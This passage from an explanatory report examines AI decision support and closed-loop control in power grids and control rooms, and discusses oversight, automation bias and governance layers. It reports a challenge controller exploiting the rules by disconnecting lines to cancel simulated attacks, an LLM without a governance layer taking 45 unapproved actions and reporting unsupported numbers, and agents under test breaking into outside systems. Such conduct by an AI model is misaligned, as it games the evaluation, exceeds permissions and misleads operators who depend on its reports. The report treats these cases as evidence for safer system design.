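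RTE's stated aim was an assistant for operators rather than a fully autonomous system. RTE does run closed-loop control in local areas of about ten substations, but with a different method, model predictive control, in which software repeatedly computes the best next actions from an explicit model of the grid. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes this controller, which follows targets that a higher layer of the control system sets.

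### The 2026 challenge

The newest competition results come from a challenge run for AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic control. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) entered a controller with no learned decision rule, described in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. It generates possible actions from prepared lists and by optimisation, simulates the next ten minutes for each one and chooses the action with the best predicted result.

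The controller kept the grid running in 189 of 208 final test scenarios, each a simulated week. It scored 64.39, where the maximum is 100 and an agent that does nothing gets zero on the main component. The 19 failures in four simulated years would be disastrous on a real grid, but the test is deliberately harsh, with attacks on lines in each of three regions about every 32 hours. Nearly all decisions took less than a second.

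The team also ran versions of the controller on 764 other scenarios, removing parts of it, including an optimisation program published by RTE that proposes changes to generation and storage.

| Controller | Scenarios completed out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Full controller without RTE's program | 631 |
| No action at all | 152 |
| RTE's program alone | 70 |

On its own, RTE's program did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it proposed changes that generators could not deliver. The same program helped complete 75 more scenarios when used inside the controller, which simulated each proposal before using it. This supports the idea that a physical check can make an unreliable source of proposals useful.

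Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried three learned models, and none helped. The model that suggested actions brought no detectable gain, the one that ranked them at best matched the hand-written ranking, and the one that chose them directly performed worse after training than before. The researchers limit this finding to the models they tested, and it comes from a single team.

One of the controller's successful tricks would not work on a real grid. The challenge's rules cancel an attack in a region if one of the lines it could target is already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region. This reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 across the 764 scenarios, but disconnecting one line would not stop a storm from damaging others. Without the deliberate disconnections, the controller still completed 679 scenarios, although a related rule against reconnecting lines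 remained active.

AI4REALNET has also prepared tests with people. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's summary for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios, and procedures for measuring trust and workload, but no results from human trials. The project's open-source assistant, AINETUS, is now hosted by LF Energy, a foundation for shared energy software, and RTE and TenneT are among the contributors.

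### What the calculation can miss

In most of these designs, software proposes an action, a power-flow calculation checks it and a person decides. The calculation mainly detects overloaded lines and, in its full AC version, voltages outside their limits. For these faults, supporters can make a strong case that it hardly matters where a proposal comes from. If a neural network suggests something absurd, the calculation will show the fault and the operator will reject it.

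However, the software checks each plan with the same data it used to create the plan, so the check can't catch errors in that data, such as a forecast that underestimates solar power or a wrong line limit in the network model. The GridOptions developers acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contain errors, and they list testing the plans against live data as future work.

A power-flow calculation also describes a steady state, so it does not show whether generators stay in step in the seconds after a fault or whether protection relays still work correctly in the new arrangement. Groeneveld and colleagues state that a plan without overloads in their DC calculation may still have problems with voltage, stability or protection. GridOptions' full calculation can detect some of these problems, but its developers left checks on dynamic stability for later versions. NESO found no tool that handles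 line loading, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale.

GridOptions specifies and checks one arrangement for each hour, but moving from one to the next can take several switching operations. A line could be overloaded partway through, even though the arrangements at the start and end are both safe. Some switches need a person on site, which makes the intermediate state last longer. The voltages on two busbars may also be too far out of step for staff to close the coupler between them. The developers want to add a check that the switching is possible.

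The calculation also cannot reveal a better plan that the search missed. In the Dutch test, an operator who saw only the evolutionary algorithm's plans might have paid for redispatch when a single switching change would have been enough.

Two checks give less protection when they can fail for the same reason. Suppose 100 proposals are unsafe, the calculation catches 90% of them and the operator catches 90% of the rest. Only one unsafe proposal gets through. Now suppose 20 of the 100 are unsafe because the network model has a wrong line limit. The calculation passes all 20, and the operator sees no warning. If the operator still catches half of those 20, and both checks work as before on the other 80, about 11 unsafe proposals get through in total. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, would have the same weakness if the proof used the same faulty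 model.

### Whether operators catch bad advice

People tend to accept automated suggestions too readily, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Unlike the participants, grid operators have years of training and are responsible for the result, but checking a switching plan also takes effort, and operators may have much less time for it.

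The best evidence from a control room so far is about whether operators can use the software. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it, giving each 11 small tasks. The average score was 90 out of 100, nobody failed a task and four people needed no help. The operators' trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100.

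Three of the eight then used the tool freely, and rated its workload at zero and its usability at 92 out of 100. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they did so well on the tasks, so the other five might have been less positive. The three sometimes skipped the drawing that shows the exact switching actions because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time when a plan is familiar, but they could miss a mistake in a plan that only looks familiar.

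The study did not include any bad advice, so it cannot show how often operators would notice it. A follow-up could plant unsafe plans among the good ones, but one for each of the eight operators would be too few. Even if they caught all eight, the miss rate could still be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% would take 59 catches without a miss. Eight planted plans per operator, 64 in all, would be enough if one catch does not make the next more likely.

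Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues argue that GridOptions reduces over-reliance because it shows several plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. This gives operators a reason to compare plans, and they can choose slightly higher loading in return for less switching. The design probably also helps with the opposite problem, in which operators ignore good advice. But the study did not compare it with a single recommendation. Showing more plans also does not protect against an error they all share, such as a wrong forecast behind all 30 plans.

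*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) suggests letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, which would give them a more independent check. It also proposes an alert when the tool recommends an action that operators have not seen before. TenneT's fixed shortlist already offers some protection because operators discuss each plan before they need it.

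These safeguards work best the evening before, when operators have time to compare plans. Koster found that during a congestion event, operators sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading. If an assistant offered advice at that moment, the person approving it would check it much less thoroughly. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), written by researchers at RTE, lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms, and recommends that operators keep solving problems by hand as part of their regular training.

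## Learned control of grid voltage in Jiangsu and of cooling in data centres

Switching advice affects the grid only if an operator acts on it. Two other projects aimed to let software act directly. In the Chinese province of Jiangsu, engineers tested Grid Mind, a system that chooses voltages for power stations. In 2018, Google gave software control of the cooling in several of its data centres, which falls under "action within fixed limits" in the earlier table of authority. Grid Mind is harder to place because its developers do not say clearly whether power stations carried out its commands.

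### Reinforcement learning in one control step

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives measurements (the state) at each step and outputs a command (the action). A formula turns the result into a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers write the formula but do not show the agent the right action, so a mistake in the formula can lead the agent to learn the wrong commands.

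*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes such a step for Jiangsu. The state is the voltages across the network and the active and reactive power on each line. The action is a voltage set point for each power station, a target that the station's own equipment then holds. During training, a power-flow calculation replaces the real grid and computes the effect of each action.

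Suppose one busbar is at 1.08 times its nominal voltage and the upper limit is 1.07. The table shows how the published formula would score some possible results, with voltages relative to nominal and line loadings in megavolt-amperes (MVA).

| Result of the action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Everything within limits, losses on the lines down 3.6% | 50 + 36 = 86 |
| Everything within limits, losses up 1% | −1.5 |
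| Everything within limits, losses up 2% or more | −100 |
| Voltages within limits, one line 10 MVA over its limit | −10 |
| The busbar still at 1.08, no line overloaded | about −0.00001 |

On these numbers, leaving the voltage too high scores better than fixing it with 1% more losses. An operator would want the voltage fixed even if losses rose, but the formula as printed ranks the two outcomes the other way round. An action that fixes the voltage and also cuts losses scores far higher than either, and the developers may have scaled the voltages differently in their code.

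Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, found that the penalty for failure mattered less than the reward for success. Their agent failed to learn when success earned nothing. It needed 3,400 training steps when success earned 1 point and about 900 when it earned 80 or more. A flat penalty of 1 point for every failure worked as well as a carefully graded one when success earned 1,000 points.

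### From a test network to a city's grid

The first version of Grid Mind worked on a standard test network with 14 busbars and five generators. The agent chose one of five voltages for each generator, which gave it 3,125 possible actions. Diao, Wang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated cases with randomly varied demand (*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It needed two attempts to bring every voltage within limits in the eighth case, but by the 5,000th it corrected six voltages that were outside the limits in a single attempt.

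Thayer and Overbye (2020), who were not part of the project, repeated this experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* and looked at which actions the agent took. They confirmed that it solved every test case when all lines were in service, but found that it used only two of its 3,125 actions. Every case began with voltages that were too high, so the agent had learned two settings that always worked.

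With one line out of service, the success rate fell to 83.8%, or about 810 failures in 5,000 cases. If its first action failed, the agent sometimes repeated that action until the test ended or kept cycling through the same sequence, whereas an operator would try something else. Thayer and Overbye changed the algorithm to prevent the repetition, but concluded that such agents did not yet consistently outperform conventional methods.

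In November 2019 the developers installed a later version in the control centre of the Jiangsu subsidiary of State Grid, China's largest grid company. The trial covered the high-voltage network around the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators at five power stations. Every five minutes the software took a snapshot of the grid from the energy management system.

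Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, Diao, Shi and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots. They report that the agent gave valid commands for 99.41% of them, which leaves about 43 failures. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its limits. The agent fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five. Line losses fell by 3.64% on average, and each decision took less than 20 milliseconds.

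These are good results, but the test was easy. The developers made two extra copies of the data, shuffled them and put 80% into training and 20% into testing. If they shuffled all three copies together, about 96% of the test snapshots also had an identical copy in the training set. (The chance that a test snapshot's other two copies were both in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.) Even without copies, snapshots taken five minutes apart are often nearly the same. The developers also retrained the agent and updated it twice a week during the trial. Six weeks contain about 12,100 five-minute intervals, so the snapshots cover only 60% of the period, and the paper does not explain the gap.

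Zhou and colleagues ran a harder test on 10,433 snapshots from the same control centre, holding back 1,000 for testing. They compared the agent with random guessing and with imitation learning, in which a neural network copies actions that have already succeeded.

| Method | Unsolved cases out of 1,000 | Average steps to solve a case |
|---|---|---|
| Random set points, up to 1,000 tries | 13 | 12.0 |
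| Agent, with some randomness in its actions | 16 | 2.9 |
| Agent, always taking its preferred action | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 21 | 1 |

Random guessing solved nine of the agent's 22 failures, so at least nine had a solution. Trying random settings on a live grid would be reckless, but doing so in a simulator takes little computation, so the software could search for longer before passing a problem to an operator. The cases that random guessing could not solve lay in a distinct region of the data. A simple check might therefore spot many of them in advance, and operators could then use equipment that the agent did not control.

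About 14% of the Zhangjiagang snapshots had a voltage problem, which is roughly 40 a day with one snapshot every five minutes. If the agent failed on 2.2% of those, an operator would have to handle about six failures a week, which is manageable for an advisory system. The papers do not describe what the control room did when the agent failed.

The agent may also have achieved much of its reduction in losses by running the grid closer to its upper voltage limit, which would leave less room for voltage to rise safely. For a given amount of power, current falls as voltage rises, and losses vary with the square of the current, so raising every voltage by 1.9% would cut losses by about 3.6%. The reward depends only on the grid's present state and has no term for spare reactive power or the N-1 rule.

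*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operating data from the East China Grid to train agents to correct frequency problems by adjusting power stations. Three of the agents solved every frequency problem but left overloaded lines in 68, 86 and 16 cases. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with European grid operators, also reports that existing methods have difficulty handling the hard physical limits of real networks.

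### Who carried out Grid Mind's commands

Grid Mind appears to have been an advisory system. Diao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that human operators would verify each action before it was implemented. In their slides, *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) put a box marked "Supervisor Verification" between the agent's suggestion and the grid. They expected the software to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of a grid-operating "robot" only in the long term.

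The paper on Zhangjiagang is less clear about whether the agent worked in closed loop. It says that the agent adjusted the set points every five minutes, but it also calls its results numerical simulations in a real-time environment. It mentions a separate pilot, then under way, to apply learned voltage control "in a closed-loop form" by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. The developers would be unlikely to describe closed-loop use as a separate pilot if the main system already worked that way. Duan, one of the developers, calls the agent "closed-loop" on the project page *Grid Mind* but says that it supports grid operators.

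The software most likely worked on live data and sent its commands to a calculation or a screen. If so, the 3.64% saving was calculated, not measured on the lines. The figure also comes from the developers, whose work State Grid funded. The independent evidence from Thayer and Overbye covers only the first version on a small test network. The papers give no results from the closed-loop pilot.

China was already using automatic voltage control before Grid Mind. Tsinghua University credits Sun Hongbin and his team with installing such a system in the power grid. A fair test would compare Grid Mind with a conventional system of this kind, but the Zhangjiagang results only compare losses before and after the agent acted.

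For the same reason, news of more automation in Chinese grids does not show that learned agents control them. In October 2025, State Grid announced that Jiangsu had what the company itself called China's most comprehensive regional system for managing energy storage (Jiangsu Provincial Government, *Jiangsu builds China's most comprehensive energy-storage management system*, 2025). Demand in the province has peaked at 156,000 MW, and it has more than 100,000 MW of renewable capacity, so central control of storage is valuable there. But a dispatch program can provide that control with ordinary optimisation.

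In March 2026, researchers at China Southern Power Grid, another large grid company, published a survey of the wider field, *Review and Prospect of Advanced Control Technologies for Digital Power Grid* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The survey shows that grid companies are actively working on the subject. Determining how much authority a particular system has would require other evidence, such as logs that separate the commands equipment carried out automatically from those an operator approved.

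### Google's cooling control

At first, Google's system made recommendations and data centre managers decided whether to follow them. The energy used for cooling fell by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that Google then moved to direct control because operators had told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

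The system acts every five minutes. It collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software then looks for the combination that uses the least energy while staying within safety limits.

A proposed action has to pass several checks before it reaches the equipment. The software estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discards those with low confidence. It also applies safety limits defined by the data centre's operators. Google's cloud service then sends the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits. This last check is valuable because it does not depend on the neural networks' predictions, but it may still miss a problem if a faulty sensor gives both systems wrong readings.

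Other safeguards deal with failures after an action has been carried out. Software continuously monitors the plant and keeps the cloud service in contact with the site. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control automatically shifts to a neutral state, gradually enough to prevent sudden changes in the equipment. Operators can also take over at any time. The site then returns to the rules that would normally run it.

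Google restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for more safety. Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. These are company figures, and because they compare the plant with its own past, other changes at the sites could explain part of the gain. Gamble and Gao also do not say how often the safeguards were triggered, which would help show how much the system needed them.

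Sources disagree about whether Google's cooling system used reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as unconfirmed, because a system that predicts the effects of actions and picks the best could also be predictive control. The label matters less than the design, which determines when dangerous actions can be caught. Google's networks score possible actions, so other code can remove the dangerous ones before the choice is made, whereas the Jiangsu agent's network outputs the set points directly, so any check has to come afterwards.

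### Trials in two commercial buildings

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind later tried a similar method with Trane, which provides building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives much more detail than Google had published in 2018. There were two trials, one at a university and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent controlled the chillers (large refrigeration machines that cool water for the buildings) and their pumps and cooling towers.

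Every five minutes the agent read 50 measurements and considered up to 100,000 possible actions. It used several neural networks trained on the same data and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. It added a margin for this uncertainty to each prediction and rejected any action that might break a limit. If the limit on water temperature were 7.0°C, for example, it would reject an action with a predicted temperature of 6.8°C and a margin of 0.3°C.

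The agent also added a margin for uncertainty to its predictions of energy use. In an invented example, it predicts that action A will use 410 kW, with a margin of 40 kW, and that action B will use 425 kW, with a margin of 10 kW. It scores A at 450 and B at 435, so it picks B. At some steps, however, the agent favoured actions with uncertain effects, because trying them produced useful training data. Such exploration is acceptable when the worst likely result is a warm office, but it would be very hard to justify on a grid already short of reactive power.

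Each trial lasted three months. The agent and Trane's ordinary controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, leaving out the first two hours after each switch. The agent used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and it kept within the comfort limits about as often as the ordinary controller did. These trials are better evidence than Google's earlier comparison with past performance, although employees of the companies involved ran them and wrote the paper. Trane had tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, so savings might be larger in a typical building.

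The cooling agent saved the least energy when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the equipment was running near its maximum capacity, which left little to optimise. Grid control probably has a similar limitation, because an agent that shifts reactive power between generators has few options once those generators are at their limits.

The worst problem came from the historical data. The ordinary controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed. A model trained on this data could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand alone, so its average error did not reveal that its predictions did not depend on the settings. Such a model is useless for control because it predicts the same result whatever the agent does.

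The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers running, and checking whether the model's prediction moved as an engineer would expect from the physics. After several dozen such tests, they cut the inputs to those that mattered and trained the model only on data from days when the agent was in control, even though they had about ten times as much data from the ordinary controller. They accepted a higher average error to get a model that responded correctly to changes in its settings. A model trained only on a grid's historical records would have the same difficulty with power station set points that rarely change.

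Writing down the limits was also difficult. The agent had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Building managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some limits conflicted, and at times no permitted action remained. In other cases the team noticed the ordinary controller doing things that the agent's rules prohibited, and worked with Trane to relax those rules.

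Sensors drifted, stuck at one value or jumped after recalibration. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team discovered others only by watching the agent closely or finding that the agent had lost control of the plant. The team used written rules instead of the neural networks to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

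The Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, have since built a cooling system whose agents trained on a simulated copy of a building, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*. Training in simulation avoids experimenting on working equipment. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the evidence from commercial buildings still consists of two field experiments, with no broad, lasting rollout.

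### Why a stressed grid is different

A bad cooling decision usually wastes electricity or makes a room too warm. In a Google data centre it could damage servers or interrupt a service, but Google gets the savings and pays for most of the damage. On a grid, the customers who lose power have usually had no say in how the operator runs the grid.

The possible savings are also small compared with the possible loss. Suppose a city's grid carries 2,000 MW and loses 1% of it, or 20 MW. Cutting those losses by 3.64% saves 0.73 MW, or about 6,400 megawatt-hours a year. A single five-hour blackout of the city would leave 10,000 megawatt-hours of demand unserved. If customers value a lost megawatt-hour at 100 times the price of a saved one, it would take more than 150 years of savings to equal the loss from one blackout. Better voltage control might also prevent blackouts, which would be a much stronger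 reason to use it than lower losses, but the Jiangsu papers do not measure this effect.

Cooling also allows more time to recover from a failure than a grid does. A tank with 100 cubic metres of chilled water can absorb 1 MW of heat for about 35 minutes while warming by 5°C. If the agent fails, the ordinary controller has that long to restart the cooling. By contrast, the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest, which affected about 2.7 million customers, unfolded in 11 minutes, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2019). An agent that acts every five minutes would have had two or three chances to act in that time.

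The third difference is whether a safe state exists. A cooling plant can usually go back to its ordinary rules and run more equipment than it needs, which uses some extra electricity. On a quiet day, a grid's generators can similarly hold their last voltage set points while an operator takes over. But if a line has just tripped, those set points may be wrong for the new network. As voltage falls, the lines and some of the equipment on them need more reactive power, which can pull the voltage down further. Holding the old set points may then lead to a collapse.

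A handover can also come too late. If an agent has kept voltages normal by using up the generators' spare reactive power, the screens may look fine until it hands over control. The operator then has a failing grid and no reserve left to support it. Cassiadoro and colleagues say that control room staff will accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it malfunctions, but this protects the grid only if the operator still has enough time and working equipment to respond.

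Closed-loop control is therefore tolerable when people or independent software can notice a fault, switch to the ordinary control method and recover before serious damage occurs. That method must also be able to take over from whatever state the agent leaves the plant in. Google's narrow limits help with both requirements because they keep the plant close to conditions its ordinary rules can handle.

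Supporters of learned control can reply that people are too slow in emergencies, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gives as a reason for developing reinforcement learning for emergency control. Protection relays already act without an operator, but their job is much narrower. An agent that coordinates a whole region has to choose among many actions in conditions that its training may not have included.

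The small pilot in Jiangsu was a more cautious way to start, since switching a few capacitors and reactors in one zone limits the damage a wrong command can do. RTE's local controllers in France are also confined to small areas. For a larger voltage agent, the operator could set aside reactive power that the agent may not use, and have separate software check every command against the N-1 rule. The software could end automatic control as soon as the margins began to shrink, while the operator still had reserves.

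## Language models in control rooms

The machine-learning systems described so far work mainly with measurements, but much control-room work involves text, such as maintenance requests, operating procedures and alarm messages. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. They can summarise a document or answer a question in ordinary language, but they can also produce a fluent answer that is wrong.

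One of the best-documented trials is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which balances the grid for about 80% of the state, according to the American Public Power Association. CAISO uses a language-model system called Genie to help staff process requests to take equipment out of service.

### Checking outage requests in California

Owners of lines, transformers and power stations send CAISO a request before they switch equipment off for maintenance. Engineers use the details in studies that test the grid for the days ahead. If a crew will disconnect a line on 11 May but the request lists 12 May, the study for 11 May will count that line as in service and may wrongly show that the grid can survive the loss of another.

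In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO compare this work to airport security, because staff have to verify every entry and a single error can have serious consequences. Staff check each request against other records and run simulations. The workload peaks in spring and autumn.

CAISO also runs RC West, which oversees reliability across much of the western United States. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that RC West receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day. Reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro is an executive at Open Access Technology International (OATI), the company that built Genie.

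Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, identifies the transmission routes or areas that an outage would affect, and suggests next steps based on written procedures and similar past outages. Separate programs, which OATI calls agents, handle different parts of the work. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, one agent scans requests and their free-form notes for terms in CAISO's dictionary and flags possible discrepancies. Another compares each request with past outages of similar equipment, and others write a nightly summary for reviewers.

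Staff can also ask Genie questions. If an engineer asks which requests could limit Path 66 tomorrow, the software searches past requests, operating procedures and public price data for relevant passages. The language model then writes an answer from those passages, with references the engineer can check. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Path 66 is the set of lines between California and Oregon, which operators also call COI. Khuhro points out that a general chatbot might take COI to mean a certificate of insurance.

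Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that Genie's suggestions will remain advisory and that operators will keep the final decision on whether an outage goes ahead. Khuhro mentions "autonomous" agents that events can trigger, but lists only analysis, monitoring and advice as their functions.

Other checks continue alongside Genie. CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) describes a 7 pm review of the next day's study with an engineer. It also describes a new rule that transmission companies must get spoken approval from an RC West operator shortly before starting the most critical planned outages. At either point, staff could still catch an error that Genie missed.

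### What the reported results cover

Latitude Media reports that OATI spent several months meeting more than 200 CAISO staff before tailoring the software. By July 2025, operators were testing four agents one at a time, partly on artificial cases. CAISO had chosen staff time as its first measure of success but was still working out how long a review took without Genie. GovTech reports that CAISO would set the criteria for success itself. At the end of the year, CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot and gave no results (Mainzer, 2025, *ISO 2025 Year in Review*).

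The first figures come from Khuhro's account of a talk by Gopinathan at a 2026 engineering conference. Khuhro says Genie is live and analyses more than 500 next-day requests each night, in under eight minutes in total, before reviewers start work. Searches for procedures and wiring diagrams that used to take minutes now take seconds. Khuhro says a new display of spare capacity in each area is also live. According to CAISO's slides from May 2026, RC West was testing an unnamed AI tool for monitoring next-day capacity, which may be this display.

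These results measure speed, and a fast review can still miss errors. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 500 nightly requests contain a serious error, and Genie flags nine of them along with 25 sound requests. If staff read only the 34 flagged requests, they avoid 93% of the reading but miss one serious error every night. If they still read all 500, they may catch the tenth error but will save much less time. Khuhro gives no error rates that would help judge this trade-off.

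When asked at the conference how to test for missed problems, the panel recommended comparing the software with older methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. That defence only works if people read some of the requests that Genie did not flag. In the example above, staff could fully check 20 randomly chosen unflagged requests each night. At a rate of one error in 466 requests, they would find one about every 23 nights, so estimating the miss rate would take months. Running Genie on old requests with known errors would be quicker.

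### Alarm floods and eGridGPT

The strongest case for language models in a control room is probably helping operators handle the many alarms that go off during a disturbance. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, puts the rate at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. A language model could summarise the alarms and find the relevant procedure.

Operators also often have less experience than their predecessors did, according to Khuhro. A veteran may remember that a certain combination of alarms came before a failure years ago, and an assistant that searches old logs could find that case for a newcomer. But newcomers, who may benefit most from such a tool, are also less likely to notice when it has found the wrong case.

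Kroposki works at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which is developing an assistant called eGridGPT. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT as a combination of a language model and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. Kroposki links the design to a theory that experienced people under pressure recognise a similar earlier case, test a response and then act. The language model would help find the earlier case, and the digital twin would test the response. One intended use is to study 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes.

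The laboratory's alarm tool, SEA-IT, ends its analysis with yes-or-no prompts. In Kroposki's example, the operator decides whether to restart a communications link, re-run a power-flow calculation or change the output of generators. Changing generator output affects the grid, while re-running a calculation does not. If both prompts look the same, a busy operator may give them equally little thought, which adds to the risk of over-reliance. The tool also displays a warning of a possible energy emergency, along with the official procedure. This use is safer because the operator can read the original text before acting.

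According to Kroposki's slides, the North American security standards currently allow no cloud services, so the laboratory wants eGridGPT to run on a utility's own computers, or even a laptop. OATI hosts Genie in its own data centres. Khuhro reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, is exploring alarm tools that keep operational data separate from the model and can run on site.

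Kroposki gives no error rates for eGridGPT or SEA-IT. A useful trial would replay recorded alarm floods through SEA-IT and a conventional filter that groups alarms by fixed rules, then measure how often each hid an important alarm and how much reading each saved.

Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The mission also funds tools to speed up interconnection studies, which examine how a new power station or large customer would affect the grid.

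### Letting the model choose tools without controlling the grid

Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, and system operators already have programs that calculate line loadings. Engineers can therefore limit the model to choosing which program to run and with what inputs. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant like this for a simulated version of the Greek transmission grid. An operator might ask it which lines will be overloaded at 6 pm.

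1. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a power-flow calculation for 6 pm. The only other output it may produce is a final answer.

2. Separate software, which the researchers call the governance layer, checks that the tool is on a list of nine and that the inputs have a valid form. It rejects an unknown tool or an impossible date.

3. If the tool does more than read data, the layer waits for the operator's approval. An approval covers one tool with one set of inputs, works once and expires after five minutes.

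4. An ordinary power-flow program does the calculation.

5. The layer gives the model a summary in which each number has a label, such as F1. The model writes its answer with the labels, and the layer replaces them with the numbers. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows the summary instead.

The layer also limits each request to five steps, so the model cannot keep calling tools indefinitely. Together, these checks take 12 to 16 milliseconds, while the language model takes about two seconds.

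None of the nine tools can open a circuit breaker or change a generator's output. The three that need approval only simulate line outages or start forecasts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. This is a strong reason not to give an agent write access to a grid and rely on its instructions to prevent misuse. A utility can also deny the assistant's account permission to send commands, so that the assistant could not operate any equipment even if the governance layer failed.

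Other projects have parts of this design. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has described agents that call conventional power-flow programs, according to Khuhro. Mylonas and colleagues found that the published description of eGridGPT includes checks by a digital twin and by people, but no mechanism that blocks a bad output while the system is running.

### Test results from the Greek model

The researchers wrote 118 tasks and ran each five times with Mistral-Nemo, a fairly small language model running on their own computer. The tasks included finding data, running power-flow calculations, handling missing data and resisting attacks. The assistant completed 93.7% of the 590 runs. In the routine tasks, it chose the right tool and inputs 96.5% of the time. It never ran an unlisted tool, exceeded the step limit or took an action without approval, and every number it displayed came from the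 tools or their inputs.

In the 11 routine runs where it chose wrongly, the assistant displayed real numbers that didn't match the question. In one task it gave the generation forecast when asked about demand, and in another it gave solar output instead of wind. In other runs it used the wrong hour or day. Each answer shows what the number measures and when, so an attentive operator can notice the mistake. At this error rate, someone who asked 50 such questions in a shift would get about two wrong answers.

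The researchers also ran each task three times with parts of the system removed. One version kept the language model but had no governance layer. Another kept the layer but replaced the model with a simple program that chose tools by fixed rules.

| | Full system | Model without the layer | Layer with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool and inputs in routine tasks | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
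| Routine tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| Answers in which every number had support | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Runs with an unapproved action | 0 | 45 | 0 |

Without the layer, the model chose tools almost as well but often reported numbers that the results did not support. It also carried out the action in all 45 runs that should have needed approval. This is good evidence that the full system's safety came from the layer, not the model.

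The fixed rules were just as safe as the full system but completed fewer tasks. Of their 42 failures, 36 were on tasks that needed two tools in a row, which the rules could not handle by design. These all used the same pair of tools, so one extra rule might have closed most of the gap. However, the requests came from templates, and real operators would phrase their questions in many more ways, which should give a language model a bigger advantage.

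None of the test's 590 runs produced a violation, but many repeated the same task, so the runs were not independent. Even 590 independent runs with no violations would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.5%. The simulated grid also divides the country's measured demand equally among 20 points, regardless of how much each area uses, so the assistant can report a calculation correctly even though the line loadings differ from those on the real grid.

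No operators took part in the test. A script took the operator's place and approved proposals automatically. In three runs the assistant proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request was for two. The test therefore does not show whether a person would have noticed the missing line. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study in a simulated control room that will measure whether operators catch answers based on the wrong data.

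### How language models fail

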